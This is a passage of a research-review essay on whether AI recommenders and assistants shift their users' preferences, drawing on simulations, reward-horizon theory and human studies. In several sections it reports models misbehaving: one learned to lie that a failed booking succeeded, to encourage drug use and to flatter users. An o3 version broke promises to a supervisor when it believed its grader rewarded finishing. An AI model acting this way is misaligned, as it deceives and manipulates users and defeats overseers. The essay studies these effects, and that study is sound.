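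The same thing happened in a simulated news feed, where seeing a topic at the top always raised a reader's interest in it. Recommenders trained with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately, and their readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that, the outer loop produced less drift than ordinary training, perhaps because weak learners didn't learn to gain from shifting readers' interests. Rotating the learners among different groups of readers, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the small game but poorly in the news feed.

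Krueger and colleagues add that hiding an incentive to change people is different from giving a system an incentive to keep them as they are. They usually prefer hiding the incentive, because it leaves people free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

### Polarise first, recommend later

Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to know how a feed that does look ahead could come to change its readers. They drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest version, the system recommends a post, the recommendation affects the record of what the user has clicked, and the record determines the reward.

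That version leaves something out. Imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but if the next article is about national politics, the first is more likely to click. So the diagram also needs the user's hidden opinions, which affect what she clicks and which recommendations can affect in turn. Adding them creates a second path to reward:

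recommendation → the user's opinions → her later clicks → reward.

To follow this path, the system only has to learn that certain posts, shown early, tend to precede many clicks later, which it can do without representing her opinions at all.

To test whether a system would learn this, the two researchers simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. A moderately left-wing user began at 30% for left-wing posts, 25% for centrist posts and 10% for right-wing posts. Right-wing users had matching figures for their own side, and a centrist began at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for each of the others. Under a rule loosely based on social media research, a post from the opposing side made left-wing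 and right-wing users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The researchers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. With left-wing users, the trained system typically spent about the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing posts, which they now liked more than before. The system did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same strategy with users whose starting opinions had not appeared in training. The centrist user, who had no opposing side, mostly got centrist posts.

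A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, a figure invented for the example. Thirty left-wing posts at 40% would get 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise her chance of clicking left-wing posts to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. If the session had only five posts, showing even one right-wing post first would lower the total from 2 clicks to 1.86.

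Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then kept recommending whichever source had done best. It received similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a safer policy would have done nearly as well. That reading is generous, because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised people, if only incidentally, and then received higher rewards as a result.

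### How far ahead is too far

The system gained by changing the user in the thirty-post session but not in the five-post session. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2024 paper. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it makes a person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Their theorem covers the real-time objective, which adds up a user's reactions as she has them.

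The theorem concerns a user who can be in one of two cognitive states. She starts in the first, a certain action by the system is sure to move her to the second, and she can't go back. Let r₀ be the highest average reward per step that the system can get from her in the long run if it never changes her, and r₁ an average it can get once it has. If

r₁ − r₀ > ε

for some positive margin ε, then once the optimisation horizon H is long enough, every best-scoring policy changes her. The margin can be tiny and the cost of changing her can be large, because the cost comes once and the gain keeps coming.

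Suppose Nora gives her assistant 10 points of approval a week while she puts friends first, and would give it 11 if she put work first. Changing her takes 20 weeks, during which the unwelcome advice annoys her and she gives only 5. Over H weeks, changing her earns 20 × 5 + 11 × (H − 20) = 11H − 120 points, and leaving her alone earns 10H, so changing her earns more once H is greater than 120. A system trained on one year of her reactions would therefore leave her alone, but a system trained on three years of them would change her.

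The theorem depends heavily on the condition that she can't go back. If the change wore off and the assistant had to start again every 100 weeks, each round would earn 100 + 80 × 11 = 980 points, compared with 1,000 for leaving her alone, so changing her wouldn't be worthwhile over any horizon. The theorem therefore applies best to lasting changes, which are also the changes a person has most reason to object to.

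Keeping horizons short isn't a safe solution either, as clickbait shows. Suppose a reader who trusts a feed gives it 3 points for a piece of clickbait and 2 for a news story. After one piece of clickbait she trusts it less, and from then on gives it 1 point for clickbait and nothing for news. A system that plans only one post ahead will choose clickbait every time. Over ten posts it gets 3 + 9 = 12 points, when news would have gotten 20, and leaves her distrustful. A system that planned ten posts ahead would take this loss into account. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

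Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and make another worthwhile. It also makes new kinds possible, since a system trained on three-step conversations can't learn a plan that needs ten steps. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive for influence. Choosing a horizon also doesn't settle whose approval the system should seek, so they compare eight objectives.

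### Assistants trained on approval

All of this was about feeds until researchers began training language models on users' feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They trained it towards the conversations these users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

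| What the user wanted | What tended to please the user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a temptation, such as drugs or theft | Support for giving in | Encourage it |
| To book a ticket, when the booking tool was broken | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant first experience | Leave out the risks, so that the user would try it |
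| Answers to political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family learned them too. In another experiment with the conversations about temptation, only some users would reward bad encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, a model trained this way scored no worse than before.

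These experiments show a model learning to win approval, not to change people. In the therapy-like conversations, the user already had the temptation and the model went along with it. Most of the conversations also ended after one or two exchanges, too soon for anyone's values to shift. The experiment with the broken booking tool comes closer to showing a model change its user, because a model that couldn't book a ticket learned to make the customer less sure she wanted one, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in that weather. If she then decides to stay at home, her wants have moved towards what the system could supply, and she has no failed booking to complain about.

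Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data hardly helped, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With the booking tool, though, the resulting model stopped lying but steered customers away from the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Six months later, OpenAI had a related public failure with real users. It acknowledged that the GPT-4o update of April 2025, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's automated tests had looked good, as had users' reactions in a small trial. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the tests that decided whether a model was ready didn't cover sycophancy,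 and OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' reactions. Staff first tried to limit the damage by changing the model's standing instructions, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI hasn't shown that the GPT‑4o update changed what anyone wanted, and the update was probably not in use long enough to do so. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible way to discourage answers that, like clickbait, please users only briefly. But it also lengthens the system's horizon. By Carroll and colleagues' theorem, a longer horizon can make it worthwhile to change the people whose satisfaction OpenAI is measuring.

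### Does training teach a model to want approval?

A model that praises ambition because praise happened to score well in training has learned a habit. It would be more worrying if training taught a model to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards, and then do that. The two look alike in ordinary use, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

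Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it couldn't finish without a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor that it would not use that tool.

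| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns someone wanted honesty, and the columns differed only in who that person was. The late version's behavior depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leaders, but their choices between users and leaders changed little.

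Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tested, and note that a model might track its grader when it writes code but rely on simpler habits when it chats. No model in these experiments changed a user. But in much of an assistant's training, the grader is a person's approval or a prediction of it. If a model had learned to seek whatever its grader rewards, and its grader was Nora's rating next month, changing Nora would be another way to get a good rating, like lying about a booking or flattering her.

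### Doubts about the argument

In nearly all of these experiments, the designers decided in advance how users would react. Krueger and colleagues say that readers' interests drift in their news feed because they built it that way. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and their users' "opinions" are only probabilities of clicking. A sceptic can reasonably say that such a simulation proves only that a good optimiser finds whatever effects its designer built in. Real people might also resist in ways that simulated ones don't. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained language models to win over simulated audiences, suggests that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish a model for making things up.

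Only experiments on people can establish the second premise, that systems can change people, and they give it uneven support. Conversations with chatbots do shift opinions, though much of the effect fades within months, and most experiments on feeds have found little change. The simulations show that once there is a way for a system to gain by changing people, ordinary training is good at finding it. The method doesn't have to work on everyone, as the experiment with 2% of users shows. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments taught models to mislead the real people evaluating them. In records of real chats, users have tended to rate disempowering conversations more highly than others.

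The third premise looks weaker for assistants than for feeds. Developers mostly train assistants on judgments about a single reply or conversation. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, describes these judgments as cheap to collect and biased towards whatever soothes the user now. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) likewise finds that current reinforcement learning for language models counts only immediate preferences. Training over longer horizons is also hard. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was so unstable that the model became no more harmful than it did with one or two steps. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, found it much harder to predict from a reply whether a user will come back than whether she will leave a heart.

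But a developer's choice of which model to release can work like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 generations of models with the stated aim of increasing engagement. Its main reward came from paid annotators' judgments of single replies, but it also used a prediction of whether the user would write back within ten minutes to help select training examples. The team tested eight generations on real users for seven days each. Seven increased engagement, and the best raised one measure of how much people engaged by 19.4%.

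A loop like that can reward effects that take a week to appear, even if the training inside it optimises only for the next reply. But a seven-day test would not reward a model for making people lonelier, and so keener to chat, over twelve months. The test selects whatever raises use within the week, along with any longer-term effects, which it doesn't measure. For now, then, there is a better case that assistants change people as a side effect than that they do so because the change is rewarded.

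This could change, because developers have good reasons to look further ahead. *Long-term Measurements* recommends doing so, so that training can penalise harm that builds up slowly. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains models on simulated engagement to improve long-term satisfaction, but acknowledges that others could use such simulations to make a system addictive. Whether a longer horizon protects people depends on which outcome the developer measures at the end of it. A system rewarded for the user's health or sleep gains by improving them, but one rewarded for her satisfaction can gain by changing what satisfies her.

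Finally, a system may have an incentive to change its user and not act on it, just as many shop assistants paid on commission don't lie to customers, though they have an incentive to. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the two separately. User tampering is learnable if the system could raise its reward by affecting the user's opinions. The system exploits it only if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering may be learnable but never exploited, because the system is too weak, was trained too briefly or never tries the actions that would raise its reward.

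That is a good reason not to accuse a particular assistant based on its training alone. It is less reassuring about future assistants, because better optimisers miss fewer opportunities. In the news feed, only the more accurate recommenders found the incentive, and o3 followed its grader more closely as training went on. Williams and colleagues' model started out well behaved and had no special method for exploring, but it still learned to encourage drug use.

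### If nobody gains

The ratings version of Nora's year surprisingly doesn't count as user tampering under the second of Kasirzadeh and Evans's definitions. If the developer had run the same training on people whose priorities could never change, those people would have liked praise for ambition just as much, and the assistant would have learned to give it just as often. The assistant gained from each compliment when Nora read it, and her caring less about her friends by December added nothing to that gain.

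Now suppose the developer had counted a full year of ratings, and that people who put work first give higher ratings because they use the assistant for things it does well. Training might then favour the same compliments partly because they lead people to put work first, which would be user tampering. But if the replies were identical, Nora would still end the year 4 points from her baseline, so the system's gain doesn't affect whether she changed or by how much.

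Carroll and colleagues' definitions separate influence from incentive in the same way. They measure influence against what would have happened without the system, whereas an incentive depends on which policies score best. A system can have an incentive to change a person but lack the ability to do it. It can also influence a person a great deal while gaining nothing from the change, as the assistant did in the ratings version.

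If a friend encourages Nora to work harder, his motive doesn't change how she came to prefer work, provided he would have used the same words either way. One could object that the motive still affects what has happened to her, because he has advised her if he thinks she would be happier, but used her if he wants her out of the way on Thursday evenings. She would certainly want to know which it was, but she would mostly learn about him and whether to trust his next piece of advice.

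The gain can still matter indirectly, by shaping how the system influences the user, if fair advice has to depend on the facts. The honest friend would have dropped the subject if Nora had been exhausted, while the scheming one would have found another argument. Similarly, if two assistants happened to give her matching replies all year, but one based them on her circumstances and the other on the ratings she would give later, only the first was advising her. A tester could tell them apart by trying both with invented users in different circumstances, even without knowing how the developers had trained them.

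Blame depends much more on what people knew. A developer that has never measured how a year of use changes people may be careless, but it is less to blame than one that found the drift, noticed that it raised usage and left it alone. OpenAI was somewhere in between. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it overruled its testers' unease because users seemed happy. A developer can be to blame whether or not its model intended anything. Williams and colleagues looked for intentions in the reasoning their model wrote out before replying, which nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They doubt that such reasoning shows how the model reached its answers.

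Knowing whether a system gains by changing its user mostly helps predict what it will do next. Nothing pushes a side effect to keep growing, and removing its cause should remove it. If Nora's assistant praises promotions only because raters liked that tone, her developer can train it to be as warm about birthday parties, and that should fix the problem. But if the developer also scores the assistant on how much she uses it a year later, and people with fewer social plans use it more, then correcting the tone removes only one way of raising that score. The next version might be even-handed about parties but suggest, every Thursday at six, that she finish one more thing before she goes out.

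## What studies of chatbot users have measured

Conversations designed to persuade shift people's opinions, but Nora's assistant was not trying to win an argument, and she used it for a year. Some researchers now follow chatbot users over days or weeks, which is closer to her situation.

### What would count as evidence

A survey that found differences between people who use an assistant and people who don't would be weak evidence that the assistant changed its users. If people who had used one for a year were more likely to rank work above friends than people who hadn't, the reason might be that ambitious people are more likely to use assistants. A convincing study of whether an assistant changed its users, and whether they would mind the change, would meet five conditions.

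| Condition | What it means | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers decide by lot who gets which assistant | Ambitious people choose the assistant, and it gets the credit for their ambition |
| Baseline | A comparison group shows how people would have changed anyway | Everyone cares more about work after a year of rising rents |
| Persistence | Researchers ask again weeks or months later | A shift that lasts an afternoon looks like a new priority |
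| Spread | The change shows up in matters the assistant never discussed | A new answer to one question passes for a new value |
| Reflective verdict | People learn how they changed and why, then say whether they would keep the change | Welcome and unwelcome changes look the same |

Putting an opinion into words can change it even if nobody replies. To account for this, the control group in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which tested spoken conversations with GPT-4o, recorded a short statement of their views instead of talking to the model. The researchers also asked only one question about the main belief beforehand, alongside two unrelated ones, so that people wouldn't feel tied to their first answer.

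Research on political persuasion gives a rough benchmark for how much of a chatbot's influence persists. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports experiments with 76,977 people, found that 36% to 42% of a persuasive chat's immediate effect remained a month later.

### Eight weeks of arguments nobody asked for

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test of slow, hidden influence, a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's initial view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally in conversation. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

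Eight weeks with the stealthy chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions follow a bell curve, the stealthy chatbot would have moved someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and the open conversation to the 64th.

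An effect of 0.034 is hard to tell from no effect. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it. The experiment is good evidence that the stealthy chatbot had little effect on average, but much weaker evidence that it had any effect.

The average may hide large differences between users, though. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may not mention economic policy for weeks. If one user in ten discussed it and moved by 0.34, and the other nine did neither, the average would be 0.034, even though stealth had worked about as well as open persuasion on the users who discussed the policy. The average would be the same if everyone had discussed the policy and hardly anyone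 had been persuaded. Someone worried about an election can treat these two possibilities alike, but the difference matters to Nora, who discusses how to divide her time with her assistant almost every morning.

The advantage of Kalla's open conversation more likely came from its focus on the policy than from its openness. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on British policy issues, in one condition by showing people the chatbot's actual instructions before they began. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Kalla's open conversation also took place at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of anything the stealthy chatbot had argued in the first week.

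Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had made a similar argument nine days earlier. Unlike people in experiments, who have agreed to pay attention, voters can ignore a message. When one American campaign used chatbots to canvass by text, only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters contacted.

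This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are swinging elections. It is less reassuring about personal advice, because people who want advice choose to give the chatbot their attention. Nora opened the app without any prompting, raised the subject and read the answer. The people in Kalla's experiment could also use their chatbot for their own purposes, so its influence was probably limited by how often they talked about the policy, or how firmly they held their views on it.

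The study also covered only eight weeks, so the effect over a year has to be estimated. If the stealthy chatbot's effect kept growing at the same rate and none of it faded, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations after 52 weeks. But if 40% of any shift survived each month, as with persuasive political chats, the effect would level off at about 0.04 standard deviations. The second figure seems more plausible for an opinion about economic policy. A priority that someone acts on every day might fade more slowly, because each action, such as cancelling a dinner, reinforces it.

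### Five minutes on a moral question

A much smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same wrong again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight wrongs again.

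The person's first rating of a wrong determined which way the chatbot argued. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. All 47 people who returned had heard the case for leniency, but only 26 had heard the case for strictness.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
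| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These shifts are large for five minutes of conversation, and they didn't fade. But splitting the ratings by their starting point introduces regression to the mean. An unusually high or low answer is partly due to chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading, so the next answer tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has happened in between. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings would have drifted anyway.

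Suppose that ratings average 6 and that, without any persuasion, they would move 30% of the way to that average over two weeks. With this invented figure of 30%, 3.19 would become 4.03 and 7.48 would become 7.04, which would account for more than half of each shift. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, because their figures combine high and low starting ratings, and the average would hardly move if the high ones fell and the low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The simplest check would be to split the neutral ratings at 5 as well and see whether the average of each half changed.

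The experiment also gives little sign that the chatbot's influence spread to other judgments. Participants said how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those answers had disappeared after two weeks. When the arguments for strictness and leniency were considered separately, punishment rose only among people who had heard the case for strictness, and only at the follow-up. The researchers call the changes they found changes in moral values, but a value guides judgments across many situations, and they measured judgments of the same situations the chatbot had discussed. Three of their eight wrongs involved favouritism, by a manager, a judge and a teammate. It would have been better evidence of a changed value if a conversation about the manager had made someone more lenient towards the judge.

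The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their evidence is indirect. People rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Someone could notice that a chatbot was arguing with her about nepotism and still like it as much as one that asked about her dog. Asking participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds would have been more informative.

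*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured detection more directly, in an experiment where people browsed a catalogue of e-books and picked one to receive. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, but only 17.9% detected the persuasion. When the chatbot also concealed its intent, detection fell to 9.5%. The researchers then tested whether people would keep their book or take a dollar instead. That choice is closer to a judgement of the influence than a rating of the chatbot is, at least if people know about the steering when they choose.

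The Hong Kong result conflicts with Kalla's less than it appears to, because all five minutes of each persuasive conversation in Hong Kong were about the wrongdoing in question. Those conversations were more like Kalla's open conversation, which also had a large effect, than like eight weeks in which a policy might come up now and then. Both experiments suggest that a chatbot can change a person's answer when the person is already discussing the question with it.

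Other differences would also make the Hong Kong effects larger. The researchers had picked wrongs that people in a pilot study judged with only moderate confidence, and such judgments are probably easier to change than a view on economic policy. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, when they could easily guess that the researchers expected a change. A small study that finds a statistically significant effect also tends to overestimate its size, because a modest effect usually reaches significance in a small sample only when chance inflates it. The experiment with 3,160 people over eight weeks should therefore count for much more than the one with 53 people over an afternoon when guessing what a year of hidden influence does to an average user. Neither experiment tested influence on a priority that the user herself brings up every day.

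### Repeated use and one-sided advice

An assistant with a memory feature might have more influence, since it can fit its advice to the person. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people. Each person talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on set topics such as repairing a strained friendship. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with memory of earlier sessions, one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, or one with no information about them.

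Over the five days, how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation had some effect on what people disclosed and how they received advice. Seeking advice from the chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people.

The experiment is stronger evidence about personalisation than about repeated use, because everyone used a chatbot for all five days and there was no comparison group without one. People who spend a week answering questions about their relationships might come to see advice differently even if they had kept a diary instead. The chatbot was also milder than it might have been, because the researchers had rewritten its instructions to stop it from escalating the emotional content of conversations, as it had in a two-day pilot with 119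 people.

If repeated use matters more than what an assistant knows about its user, switching off memory wouldn't protect Nora much. But the researchers mostly measured attitudes to the assistant and to asking for advice, so their results mainly suggest how Nora's own attitudes to these would likely change. She could come to feel close to an assistant without caring less about her friends.

The assistant's advice to her about those friends may matter more. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that language models gave more sycophantic advice than people recruited online. In experiments published in 2026, Cheng's team found that sycophantic advice about interpersonal conflicts reduced people's intentions to act considerately towards others. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes these people as less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that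 they were right. Also in 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure could lower people's satisfaction with their human interactions.

Suppose Nora misses a friend's birthday dinner and asks the assistant whether she should apologise. It tells her that she had a deadline and that a good friend would understand. That may be true, but the assistant has heard only her side, and if it would have reassured her whatever she had done, she can't learn from its answer who was in the wrong. She doesn't call her friend. She still ranks work and friends as she did that morning, but the friendship is slightly weaker, and if she keeps skipping such calls for a year, she could end up with fewer friends.

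Ibrahim and colleagues' result is also a kind of spread, since talking to a chatbot affected how people felt about talking to other people. An intention not to apologise is narrower because it concerns the conflict the person has just discussed. She may also change her mind when she next sees her friend.

People don't follow all the advice a chatbot gives them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These results suggest that people weigh the reasons a chatbot gives them. Weighing reasons protects them less against sycophantic advice, which may come with good reasons for one side.

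### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also measure an assistant's effect on its users by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

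| Measure | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | Yes |

The effect on loneliness would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th during the two-week break from AI, and to about the 43rd at the follow-up. Participants' emotional state didn't change measurably. When those who gave up AI were asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a decline or a mixed result. In 7.7% of the responses, people said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have put to an AI.

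This result supports part of the habit version of Nora's year. Her assistant never argued against her friends, but it may have reduced her contact with them just by being easier to ask. In January she might have phoned a friend about a difficult email, and they might have made a plan for Thursday during the call. By June she was giving such emails to the assistant. But the experiment doesn't match her story exactly, because she saw her friends less as a result of working more, and the participants' working time didn't change significantly.

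Zhao and colleagues also found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no relationship with how much time they spent on it each day. This is consistent with an assistant gradually becoming part of a person's routines. However, the researchers couldn't assign how long people had held an account, and those who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways, such as having jobs that keep them at a screen.

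Loneliness isn't a preference, so the experiment can't show that participants came to care less about other people. If anything, the results suggest that they still wanted company, because many sought it out once the assistant was gone. In the terms used for Nora's year, their behaviour had changed more than their preferences, which makes the change easier to reverse.

The follow-up is a limited test of what people choose after trying both arrangements. Two weeks after the break, those who had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the others did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The longer-break group may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or there may have been too few records to detect the reduction. Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up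 survey, and everyone in the experiment had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it more heavily may have turned that offer down.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year, which is closer to the period in Nora's case. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with people. But the participants chose to use the service, so something else could explain the link. A person whose friends have moved away might both talk to a chatbot more and feel worse, even if the chatbot had no effect. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why the others left.

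### Asking an assistant what is right

Experiments create some of the conditions they study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which people suffer to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values.

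A value judgment is inauthentic in this sense if it doesn't fit the person's own values. In the researchers' example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the forest is ecologically important, but an assistant pressures her, without her realising it, to accept that economic needs should come first. Her facts are still correct, but she has weighed them wrongly by her own standards. The definition applies equally if the assistant pushes someone who cares more about jobs towards protecting the forest.

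A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they rated this potential on four levels.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks its opinion on values but makes up her own mind |
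| Moderate | She regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | She systematically hands over her moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

A Claude model classified the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale. It found severe potential for distorted value judgments in about one conversation in 2,100 and severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% in software development.

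The researchers stress that the potential for change isn't the same as actual change. They give the comparison of a doctor, who could easily override what a patient wants because he controls her prescriptions and explains her condition to her. Whether he does depends on how he treats her. Similarly, someone who asks Claude whether she is a good person may get a thoughtful answer that helps her decide for herself what being good requires.

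The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, including some in which people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% and detected no distorted value judgments.

This is weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers point out that people who regret following an assistant's advice may never come back to tell it. A search for regret would also miss anyone who had come to approve of the change, as Nora had by December. It could identify her only earlier in the year, while she still had mixed feelings.

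The method could also miss gradual influence because it rated each conversation separately. If an assistant was always slightly warmer about promotions than about parties, the classifier could reasonably rate every conversation "none". To detect this difference and its effect on the user, researchers would need to compare the assistant's replies across conversations and ask the user the same questions months apart.

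Among the conversations with Claude that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. This somewhat supports the worry that training on user approval rewards such conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the higher ratings may also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which isn't necessarily bad. Only some users leave feedback, and they leave it before they know how the advice turned out.

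Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the assistant had changed, different people were leaving feedback, or users had come to trust it more.

### Drift and revision in scripted users

Someone who reads months of conversations still has to decide which changes of mind were reasonable. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard test, for how language models handle this problem. It calls a change "revision" when new evidence causes it and "drift" when the model's repeated nudging does.

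The benchmark contains 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a simulated day apart. A quarter of the series concern personal values, including career priorities. Between sessions, a script determines which of four things happens: the user keeps her view, revises it after new evidence, contradicts something she said earlier, or meets no new evidence in a conversation designed to test whether the model nudges her.

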